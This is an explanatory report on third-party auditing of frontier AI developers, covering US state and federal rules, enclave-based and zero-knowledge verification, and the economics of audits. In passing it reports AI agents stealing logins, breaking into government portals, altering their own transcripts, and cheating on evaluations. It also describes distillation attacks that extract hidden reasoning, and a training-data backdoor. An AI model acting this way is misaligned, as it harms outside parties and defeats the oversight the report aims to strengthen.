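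The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), drops both. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit carried out to the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Audited companies therefore get no immunity or presumption in their favour, but they can use the audit as evidence. The other side could use it too, because the clause applies whether or not the audit's result was good. If the coding agent stole a customer's password next year, the customer's lawyers could point out that the auditor had already reported two stolen logins.

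Virginia may follow with a licensing law. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that legislators there have told a state commission to recommend one, which they could consider in early 2027.

### Federal testing and the White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it evaluate new models before release (reported by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, 2026). On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI security, which EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarises. The order led to a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the order allows 30 days for a review, down from 90 in an earlier draft that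 drew industry objections.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials finished the framework by their August deadline and briefed the leading companies on it but kept the text private. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* notes that companies outside the briefing might have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms. In September, a group of advocates asked the president to publish the terms (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). There are good reasons to keep some test questions secret, but if the criteria are secret too, the public can't know what a completed review means.

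The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on what models can do, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to receive the reports. The accord creates no legal duties. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding and that the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them.

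The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire their auditors by 31 December and to aim for a board committee meeting by 31 January. They set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Four weeks is long enough to sign a contract but hardly long enough to examine anything, since METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic on one fairly narrow question.

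The accord also doesn't define who can audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. Her company sells AI assurance, but her point follows from the accord's terms.

| | Who selects the examiner | Who pays | Access | Publication | Consequence |
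|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law, audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer, whatever the result | All material reasonably needed, under security rules | Redacted report within 30 days | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The company, from a state registry by 2029 | The company, whatever the result | By agreement, and the auditor must report gaps | Report goes to the company | An auditor can lose its designation or registration |
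| White House accord | The developer | The developer | Enough to assess the controls, with no details set | Report goes to a board committee | No legal penalty |
| Federal testing under the June order | The government, if the developer opts in | The government does its own testing | Models before release, for up to 30 days | Framework is confidential | No penalty for staying out |

The developer chooses the examiner in every row except the last, where it can decline the examination altogether.

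### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would examine developers | Main power or consequence |
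|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private auditors, plus federally licensed verifiers for the largest developers in the July text | A verifier can lose its licence if it misses a serious failing |
| MONITOR Act | The federal regulator | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The government can limit how fast capabilities grow, and developers are liable for unintended actions that affect others |

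The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed plan for private auditors. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Those that have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also need an assessment of whether their safeguards are adequate. The bill defines safeguards as adequate if they leave a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk, which is much harder to judge than whether a company follows its own framework.

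Only verifiers with a federal licence could make these assessments. They would have to show that they are independent of the whole AI industry, not just of one client. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, which auditors paid by their clients often lack. It would also give them a reason to list every conceivable flaw so they could later show that they had warned of it, and such long lists may be of little use to a regulator. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Transformer reports that her version sets no binding federal safety standards.

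### Private auditors, government inspectors or voluntary schemes

Supporters of licensed private auditors expect them to hire specialists faster than a government agency would, and to have a reputation to protect. The Transparency Coalition cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But Andersen's licence and reputation didn't stop it from approving those accounts. Certification didn't make Gujarat's auditors reliable either. Supporters can answer that the Gujarat experiment kept private auditors and fixed the problem by changing who chose and paid them. That is a good answer, but neither Illinois nor California has adopted such a system.

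Government inspectors don't risk losing a client when they report problems. They can also have legal powers to enter premises and demand records, and can see classified information about weapons. The British and American institutes have found problems that developers fixed before release.

But governments have their own interests, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. An inspector who answered to officials in such a dispute could be too harsh on a critic or too easy on a favoured supplier. One remedy is to give inspections to a body that buys no AI, publishes its criteria and has to defend its decisions in court. The federal framework does not meet the second condition because it is secret. Governments would also have to compete with AI companies for staff. Inspectors can cause accidents too, as the British institute did in its own tests.

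Voluntary schemes can start at once and change as the science does. METR's assessments, all voluntary, have produced some of the most informative public evidence about what happens inside AI companies. The usual objection is that a company can leave when the findings become embarrassing, as METR's agreement for its first report allowed. Defenders rightly say that voluntary work trains the auditors any later law will need. They also say that customers can insist on audits, but customers have less influence when only a few companies sell the best models, and an escaped agent may break into the systems of people who are not customers.

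Whichever model a government chooses, the audits can still look at the wrong things. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the US civil liberties group the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly built system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". Audits therefore have to cover those harms, and passing one must not shield a company from liability. The Illinois audit only partly meets the first condition, because it concerns catastrophic risk and would not cover a hiring model that rejects older applicants. California met the second when it dropped the liability protections from SB 813.

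Assessors also need tests that measure what they are supposed to. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center calls building such tests "notoriously difficult" and adds that people disagree about which risks matter most. Rules about who pays the auditor can't solve that problem, because even a fully independent auditor can still reach the wrong conclusion in good faith if the test is poor.

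A 2021 New York City law requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias and to publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The law lets employers decide whether their tools count, so an employer without a published audit might be breaking the law or might have concluded that it didn't apply. Illinois avoids this weakness by using revenue and computing power to define which developers it covers.

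Illinois could also test Gujarat's solution fairly cheaply. Its law already makes large developers share the cost of administering it, so legislators could have the state collect audit fees in the same way, pay auditors from a common fund and assign them to developers. Random assignment would make little difference at first if only three or four firms were competent and one of them had a conflict of interest. Back-checks could start sooner, because they need only a second team with the right to see the first team's evidence. For that, legislators would have to guarantee the state access to the unredacted reports and working papers, which the law doesn't do now.

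## Checking a claim without revealing the secret behind it

Even if the state chooses and pays the auditor, the developer has reasons to withhold some of the evidence she needs. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without safeguards, and rivals could learn from its training records. The auditor must also keep her test questions secret. If the developer sees them, they may end up in its training data, on purpose or by accident, and the next model's score will mean little. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models.

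The usual ways of testing a closed model expose either the auditor's questions or the developer's weights. Questions sent over the internet reach the developer's servers as readable text. If the developer gives the auditor the weights instead, it has to rely on her security. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights just to keep a test secret. Developers and auditors can reduce the exposure with supervised reading rooms, published fingerprints, secure hardware or zero-knowledge proofs, each more technically demanding than the one before.

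### Reading rooms and confidentiality terms

In a supervised reading room, the auditor works on the developer's premises or computers, under a contract that limits what she may copy or repeat. Illinois will let developers require this arrangement, and METR's staff worked similarly at Anthropic. A reading room is useful for evidence that a program can't score, such as the minutes of a release decision, and it works for models of any size.

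But outsiders then have to take the auditor's word for what she read. If the developer can redact her report, as Anthropic redacted METR's, they may never learn what persuaded her.

A reading room also does little to protect the auditor's own secrets, because the developer's staff could look at any test she runs on their computers. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that contracts and "zero-logging" rules, under which servers keep no record of the questions, have long kept outside tests confidential. All three work at Google and also co-wrote *Double Blind Evals*, which warns that a company could leak questions by mistake even if it follows such rules.

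### Fingerprints that commit a developer to one model

A developer can publish the fingerprint, or hash, of a model's weights without revealing anything useful about them. Nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash, so publishing it commits the developer to one file. If an auditor later tests a file with that hash, everyone can see that the developer didn't change the model after learning what she would ask.

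Hashing alone does not protect a short secret. If a developer published the hash of either "yes" or "no", anyone could hash both words and see which result matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the secret before hashing it, and revealing the number later.

The auditor can commit to her questions and pass mark in the same way. If the developer accuses her of switching to harder questions, she can show a court the originals. Commitments could also protect logs, such as the transcripts that agents altered in July's Hugging Face hack. If a system that the agents couldn't access had recorded a fingerprint of each transcript as they wrote it, investigators could have detected any later change.

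No one can tell from a commitment how the model behaves. A developer could also commit to many models and mention only the best one. Trask and colleagues cite a leading lab that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the top scorer. An auditor should therefore make the developer name one fingerprint before the test begins. A customer who rents a model over the internet never receives a file to hash, so she can't tell whether she is using the model the developer committed to.

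### A hidden test on secure hardware

Secure hardware can make that connection with an enclave, a sealed area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to create a private signing key. The maker also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

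When an enclave starts, the chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a new key, hashes each layer of software and signs the list of hashes. An outsider can build the same software from its public source code and compare the hashes. This works because building this software twice gives identical files, unlike training a model twice.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a full audit designed around enclaves. Suppose an auditor wants to test the hospital's translator on 5,000 hidden prescriptions.

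1. The developer publishes the fingerprint of its model. The auditor agrees on the prescriptions and scoring program with a regulator and publishes their fingerprints.
2. An enclave starts and issues a signed report of its software, along with a new public key. The developer and the auditor both check the report.
3. The developer uses the key to send its weights in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with her test. Only that enclave can decrypt them.
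4. The enclave hashes the model and the test, runs the test and releases only the total: 4,988 correct out of 5,000.
5. The enclave signs a statement linking the model's fingerprint, the test's fingerprint and the score, and adds it to a public log.
6. When the hospital uses the translator, its software connects to another enclave. This one hashes the weights that the developer loads, compares the result with the log and stops if they differ. Each translation arrives with a signed statement that identifies the model and its score.

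The developer never sees the prescriptions, and the auditor never sees the weights. The hospital doesn't have to rely on anyone's claim that the tested model is the one answering, but its software must check the signatures. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests presenting the result to customers simply, much as browsers warn about websites without valid security certificates. It also notes that nobody knows how well such a system would stop an auditor from extracting the weights.

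Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on Amazon enclaves without GPUs, the chips that normally run AI models. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the same model on an ordinary GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. Most of the slowdown came from the missing GPU, since a similar processor without an enclave produced only 2.04 tokens per second.

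They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed copy scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the original scored 58.9% on the GPU with somewhat different settings. Their system can sign a statement that one file is a compressed version of another, but a customer who uses the original shouldn't assume that the copy's score applies to the original.

### The double-blind tests of 2026

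In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first tests of this kind in which both sides had real secrets. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025, in an enclave on an Nvidia H100 GPU. AVERI used unpublished safety questions from the industry group MLCommons. The Singapore institute wrote its own questions to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the British institute had used only public material: the old open model GPT-2 and part of a public biology dataset.

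Both sides may also want to hide parts of their code, which makes it hard for either to be sure that the other's code won't copy its secrets out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues describe a method that lets each side hide parts of its code, but the hidden parts can use only approved operations, such as adding tables of numbers, that can't send data anywhere.

The August tests ran in Google's cloud, and Google was also the developer that wasn't supposed to see the questions. An enclave should keep out a cloud operator that isn't colluding with the chip maker, and nothing suggests that Google tried to look. Still, the result would have been more convincing if the tests had run in a cloud that neither side owned.

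Speed is no longer a serious obstacle for many models. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran a model with 229 billion parameters with and without the secure mode. The secure mode slowed it by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. The slowdown rose to about 14% with short answers to longer prompts, and unmodified software could raise it to 30–40%. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in reporting a small slowdown, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection holds.

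### Trust in the chip maker

An attacker who extracts a chip's secret numbers may be able to sign a false statement that a test ran in an enclave. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025 that extracted secrets from enclaves by attaching a device to the computer's memory. Fixing the underlying weakness requires new hardware. The attacks require physical access, so a guarded data centre offers some protection, though not against the company that runs it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that researchers extracted the root secret from one generation of AMD processors using software alone.

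According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), chip makers have tended to sacrifice resistance to physical attacks for speed. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that customers can choose which maker's signature to trust. This approach makes a score harder to fake but the secrets easier to steal, because a flaw in any one maker's chips could expose the weights and the test.

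### Zero-knowledge proofs

A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince an auditor that a calculation on secret numbers gave a particular result, without showing her the numbers. The proof doesn't depend on a trusted chip.

These proofs rely on the fact that checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying table A by table B gives table C. The auditor can choose a random column of numbers, r, and check whether

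A(Br) = Cr

The two sides always match if C is correct. If C contains any wrong numbers, they match only when r cancels out the error. If she picks each number in r from p possible values, the chance of this is at most 1 in p, and practical systems use a p with dozens of digits. For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes about 69 billion small multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million.

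This simple check still requires the auditor to see the tables. A zero-knowledge system avoids this by combining a more elaborate version of the check with commitments. The developer first commits to its secret numbers and then answers random challenges about them. The auditor can verify the answers without learning the numbers.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this to audits. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts the next token, and the developer commits to the model's weights. The auditor reveals her test passages only after that. The developer returns a score with a proof, which she can check in under half a second. Making the proof for one 512-token passage takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times are sums of separate measurements of the main steps, not timings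 of a complete audit. At 131 seconds each, 5,000 passages would take one GPU about 7.6 days. The developer also sees the passages, so the auditor needs new ones for the next model.

Other systems prove that a particular output came from the committed model, which would expose a company that secretly switched customers to a cheaper one. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) gives figures for two of these systems, zkGPT and zkLLM.

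| System | What the developer proves | Model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | One output | GPT-2 | About 25 seconds |
| zkLLM | One output | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT | The score on one 512-token passage | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds |
| Kaizen | One training step | 10 million parameters | 882 seconds |

Gong and colleagues also found that a valid proof doesn't show how much computing a model does. A dishonest company could commit to a model that looks large but does only the work of a much smaller one, and its proofs would still be valid. This undermines claims about a model's size more than it undermines an audit score, because the score still applies to the model the company committed to.

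Proving how a developer trained a model is much harder, because the proof has to cover every training step. At Kaizen's speed, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years for a model with 10 million parameters, which is 10,000 times smaller than one with 100 billion. Proofs for adapters are more promising, because training an adapter changes far fewer numbers. *VeriLoRA* (2025) introduced the first zero-knowledge system for proving how an adapter was trained. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system that would detect undeclared training examples, skipped steps or altered settings. The hospital's supplier could use such a proof to show that it had trained its adapter on the prescriptions it declared, but not that the prescriptions were correct.

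*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) adapts a cheaper method, in which a company commits to a record of its work and an auditor checks a random sample. If 1% of the steps are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one. But if only one step in 100,000 used undeclared data, 300 checks would have just a 0.3% chance of finding it. Missing even one step could matter, because a single step in a large training run can process more text than the 250 planted documents that gave models a backdoor.

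### Changed surroundings and poor tests

A developer could serve the same model the auditor tested but add an instruction to leave out dosage warnings. If the signed statement covered only the weights, the hospital's check would still succeed. Developers can extend the check to other parts of the system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that a Microsoft service publishes a list of approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions. The service in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* compares a model's weights, configuration and the software that splits text into tokens with fixed fingerprints before loading it.

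Filters can go on such a list too, but outside tools are harder to cover. A drug database may change every day, and an agent that browses the web depends on pages nobody can fingerprint in advance. The agent also has to send information out, which an enclave is meant to restrict. Each approved change to the instructions or filters needs a new test, because the old score may no longer apply.

A signature or proof doesn't make a poor test better. An enclave would have signed the coding-agent developer's flawed test result, which counted crashed runs as passes. Secrecy can make such mistakes harder to find, because outsiders can't criticise questions they haven't seen. METR's staff discovered GPT-5.4's cheating by reading transcripts, which nobody can do if only a total score leaves the enclave. An auditor could let a second auditor examine the full test, and could publish a few questions she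 no longer plans to use. Neither step would stop the model from detecting that it was being tested.

### What would work on the largest models

Developers can already use reading rooms and fingerprints with their largest models. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which an ordinary server can hash in less than an hour.

Secure hardware could probably handle tests of any model that fits on one machine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) said in April that secure GPUs couldn't yet work together, but Asad and Grunseid have since run a 397-billion-parameter model on eight of them. They didn't test models spread across several machines, where the secure mode blocks the fastest way of moving data between GPUs. Training on eight GPUs was 10–13% slower in secure mode in most of their tests, but the largest training runs use thousands of GPUs.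 For now, secure hardware is better suited to checking a finished model than to recording how a developer trained it.

Zero-knowledge proofs are still too slow for routine use on the largest models. They could be useful sooner for small parts of a system, such as an adapter or a filter that blocks dangerous requests. No current method can prove how a developer trained a leading model from start to finish. If a developer says it never trained on patients' records, an auditor still has to read its documents, sample its data and question its engineers.

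## What verification costs the sellers of general-purpose models, and what it earns them

Verifiers can spend weeks reading a developer's documents, sampling its data and questioning its engineers, and by the time they finish, the developer may have a newer model to sell. Verification also takes money and staff time, and it can give useful information to rivals and to people with a reason to sue. In return, it may help the developer win customers, get insurance and enter regulated markets. Release dates and prices are public, so the cost of delay is easier to estimate than most of the gains.

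### The trade-off argument

One argument is that nobody can thoroughly verify a general-purpose model without making it less valuable. Much of the model's value comes from its many uses, and the more uses it has, the smaller the share anyone can test. A developer that wants verification must therefore narrow the product, slow it down or accept partial verification.

The claim about breadth is plausible because training a model is expensive, while selling it for one more use is cheap. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and each use brings in $200 million after running costs. With ten uses the developer makes a $1 billion profit, but with four it loses $200 million. Google markets its Gemini 4 Neon model for software engineering, knowledge work and science, according to a slide that Willison describes. But a company that wants only a coding agent cares how well the model codes, and some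 firms do well with a narrow product.

The claim about testing holds for individual uses. But if people in 100 occupations use a model in 40 languages with 50 sets of tools, there are 200,000 combinations to test. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% in every combination would take 3,000 tasks without a failure in each, or 600 million in total. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Neon, at its highest effort setting, cost $6.44 and took about 21 minutes per task on the firm's benchmark. At that rate, testing one combination would cost about $19,000, but testing all of them would cost about $3.9 billion and take 100,000 copies of the model three months. Everyday tasks are usually shorter than these, but the total would still be impractically large.

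An auditor who wants the average failure rate doesn't have to test every use. If she draws 3,000 customer requests at random and finds no failures, the 0.1% bound applies whether the model has ten uses or ten million. However, a model with a low average failure rate can still fail often in a rare use. If one request in 10,000 concerns drug doses, her sample has a 74% chance of including none. The hospital would learn almost nothing from her result about its translator and would have to run its own tests.

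### Auditing the company and monitoring use

Supporters of audits reply that an auditor can examine the organisation and monitor use instead of testing every use in advance. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each part of a company as often as it changes. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as security and decision-making, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor the model for changes in behaviour or settings. Auditors would state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion would lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

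This approach works better for a company's practices than for its model's behaviour, because monitoring usually finds a failure after it has happened. OpenAI documented the Medicare break-in almost two months late, through a review of old runs. Developers also can't monitor copies of a model that customers have downloaded. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new review, which matters more for AI than for products that companies update once a year.

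So the trade-off argument holds only in its mildest form, that verification of a general-purpose model stays partial. Financial audits are also partial, since accountants check a sample of transactions. The developer can test some uses without testing them all, but someone has to decide which uses are dangerous enough to test separately and who will pay for it.

### Delay

Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. An 11-week study like METR's of Anthropic, begun at Google on the first day of that run, would have ended about four weeks after Neon's release. Neon also replaced Argon, an earlier Gemini 4 model, in the Gemini app (Constantin, *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, 2026), so an audit of how Argon behaved in the app would now describe a product users no longer have. Google had also been updating quickly in the summer, when it released one version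 of its smaller Flash model three weeks after the previous one (Axios, *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model*, 2026).

A review before release delays each model, but it doesn't have to make releases less frequent. Suppose examiners took 30 days, the limit in the federal framework, to review each of Google's four models. Reviewing them one after another would take 120 days. If examiners started on each model as soon as it was ready, each would come out 30 days later than planned, and the four releases would still span seven weeks. This requires enough examiners to review several models at once, so a shortage of examiners could slow the industry more than the length of any one review.

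Even a 30-day review can be expensive for a developer. Google opened its Gemini 4 Carbon model to selected users in late October. Three weeks later, Neon scored one point higher on Artificial Analysis's index, cost about 17% less per task and finished in 21 minutes instead of 36. If a review had delayed only Carbon by a month, Carbon would have reached customers after its cheaper replacement. A rule that made every developer wait would do less commercial harm, because the delay wouldn't put any company behind its rivals, though customers would still get each improvement a month later.

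Google's experience in the summer suggests how lateness can affect a company's reputation. It had promised its flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, but the model still hadn't appeared in early September, when Google's best model ranked tenth on the same index. Fortune (2026) reported that many industry insiders doubted whether the company could still catch up, but did not attribute the delay to an audit. Google had recovered by mid-November, when it had the third-best model on the index, though a smaller company might have found that harder.

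### Fees, staff and lawsuits

For a large developer, the audit fee is a small part of the cost of verification. The top estimate for a basic audit, $600,000, is about 0.12% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company Illinois will require to have one. For a startup with $10 million in yearly revenue, it would be 6%.

Qualified auditors are harder to find than funding. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) notes that few people know both the technology and how to audit, and that the companies under audit often tempt them away with better offers. Audits also take up the developer's staff time, and the engineers best able to answer an auditor's questions may be the ones building the next model. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage expects good audits will always take some time and money because they require computing power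 and skilled labour. He also worries that if demand grows too fast, auditors will start "churning out zillions of low-grade audits" to meet deadlines.

Audits can weaken or strengthen a developer's legal position. A report like the one on the coding agent can help a customer who sues, and a company that never looked for a flaw has less evidence to hand over in court. But Brundage and colleagues note that courts haven't settled what counts as reasonable care with advanced AI, so a business that relied on a credible audit would have evidence of care to show a judge. Kahn adds that a listed company without auditors could face shareholder lawsuits or action by the Securities and Exchange Commission if a safety failure sank its share price. This became a practical matter for Anthropic when it went public in November.

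Auditors face legal risks too. A small firm that charges $600,000 could be sued for many times that by a developer whose shares fell after a bad report. Brundage and colleagues therefore expect some firms to refuse the riskiest systems, which most need an audit. They favour limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, but warn against protection so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor would be liable for harm.

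### Imitation, and why developers hide reasoning

Developers also worry that rivals will copy them. A rival could learn from published details of how a company trains its models, but it can also learn from the models' answers. In distillation, a developer sends one model many prompts and trains another model on the responses. The developer can target particular skills by choosing the prompts, according to the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank (CNAS, 2026). Much distillation is legitimate. Developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and some sell tools that let customers do the same.

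The dispute is over companies that distill other companies' models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so an individual account might not have looked unusual.

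A model's written reasoning is more useful to an imitator than its answer. A student model trained only on the answer that a floor needs 144 tiles learns one fact about one floor. If it is also shown that the floor measures 3.2 by 4.5 metres, that this makes 14.4 square metres, and that each tile covers 0.1 square metres, it can learn a method that works for other floors. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment in which student models trained on the exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security work than those trained on summaries.

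This is a large part of why developers hide reasoning from customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in early July 2026, that tried to extract hidden reasoning from its models by manipulating the conversation. It didn't break the company's encryption or get into its databases. OpenAI has since strengthened its defences. O'Shei reports that in the company's own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests new methods have cut the data imitators collect by around 90 to 99%.

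These figures come from the companies themselves, and a copy made with less data isn't necessarily much worse. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences that seem effective at first stop working once the imitator trains its model further. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* argues that most startups and research groups have very likely trained on rivals' outputs themselves to some extent, and that the real problem is using deception to get material a developer meant to keep private.

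O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to trace what an agent did. If the bank's assistant starts freezing the wrong cards, the reasoning may be the earliest sign of trouble. If the developer hides it, the bank depends more on the developer to notice the problem.

However, secrecy and verification conflict less than they seem to. Imitators in these cases got their material by using the product, not through audits. A developer can hide a model's reasoning from customers and still show it to an auditor, as four companies did for METR. Secure hardware or a supervised reading room can limit what the auditor takes away. The bank could ask for a contract requiring the developer to keep the hidden reasoning for a few months and let an agreed auditor read it after an incident. Researchers who test public products without a contract would still be unable to see that reasoning.

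### The market for "lemons"

The main economic argument for verification comes from George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"*. It explains how good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't recognise them.

Suppose careful AI products are worth 100 to buyers and careless ones 40. Sellers offer equal numbers of each, and they look alike. A buyer will pay the average value:

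0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70

If a careful product costs 80 to make, its seller loses 10 on every sale and leaves the market. Buyers then realise that only careless products remain, and the price falls to 40. Nobody sells the careful product, even though buyers would have paid up to 100 for it.

Now suppose a careful seller can prove its quality at a cost of c. It can charge 100, so its profit is

100 − 80 − c

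which is positive only if c is less than 20. Cheaper verification can therefore bring back sales that would otherwise be lost.

A certificate helps honest sellers only if careless ones can't get it. Certification would raise the price of a careless product from 40 to 100, so its seller would pay up to 60 for a certificate. If a lenient auditor certified anyone for 15, every seller would buy a certificate, buyers would stop believing them, and the price would return to 70, leaving each seller 15 worse off. Honest developers therefore have a commercial reason to want auditors to be strict, at least with their competitors.

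The result also depends on the mix of products. If a share q of them come from careful sellers, buyers pay 40 + 60q, which reaches 80 when q is two thirds. Above that share, careful sellers can stay in business without any proof.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, say that the public has no independent way to tell developers with excellent safety from those with mediocre safety. Akerlof's argument depends on this condition, but the claim comes from two campaigners for licensed verifiers, and Freedman runs an organisation that promotes them. Brundage and colleagues also expect careful developers to bear higher costs while careless ones make the same claims. These arguments about incentives don't show that careful developers are leaving the market.

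Careful sellers might not leave, partly because buyers can compare price, speed and skill, and only safety and security are hidden. If a careless product were worth 94 instead of 40, buyers would pay 97 on average and the careful seller would still make 17. Proof would raise its price by only 3, so it wouldn't buy proof that cost more than that. This may be why developers haven't rushed to pay for audits.

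The example also leaves out people who aren't buyers. Services Australia was not buying anything from OpenAI when the agent broke into its portal. A customer may pay more for a model that won't damage his own files, but probably not for one that won't damage a stranger's. Even if buyers knew everything about the models, the market would supply too little protection for third parties unless the law made developers pay for the harm.

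### What customers, insurers and regulators might pay for

Business customers have reason to want a shared audit because it saves them from repeating the same checks. If 200 banks each spent $50,000 examining the same model, they would spend $10 million in total, far more than the cost of a basic audit. They would probably also learn less, since none of them could see inside the company. Brundage and colleagues compare this with cloud computing, where standard assurance reports helped businesses become comfortable storing data on other companies' servers.

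Brundage told Kahn that large buyers may start to demand audits. A paper he wrote with colleagues recommends that governments require them too, with the strictest requirements for health and defence. But purchasing rules can only affect developers that want these buyers' business. Some frontier developers don't concentrate on business customers, or on selling anything yet, and the paper gives Safe Superintelligence Inc. as an example.

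Insurers need to know how likely a loss is before they can set a price. Suppose an insurer covers a loss of $5 million and can't tell whether the yearly chance is 1% or 3%. If it assumes 3%, it charges at least $150,000 a year. An audit that convinced it the chance was 1% could cut the premium to $50,000, so the customer would save money if the audit cost less than $100,000 a year.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) already combines audits with insurance. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including a co-founder of Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). The voice company ElevenLabs says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories to earn AIUC's certificate, which made insurance available for the agents its customers use. That averages about 417 tests per category. Even if the agents had passed every test, the results would be compatible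 with a failure rate of up to 0.7% in each category, which could be acceptable for wrong opening hours but not for leaked bank details.

ElevenLabs also says that the policies cover mistakes such as an agent giving a customer incorrect information, and that the certificate makes businesses confident enough to use its agents for important work. But ElevenLabs is describing its own product, and a rise in sales wouldn't prove that the certificate caused it.

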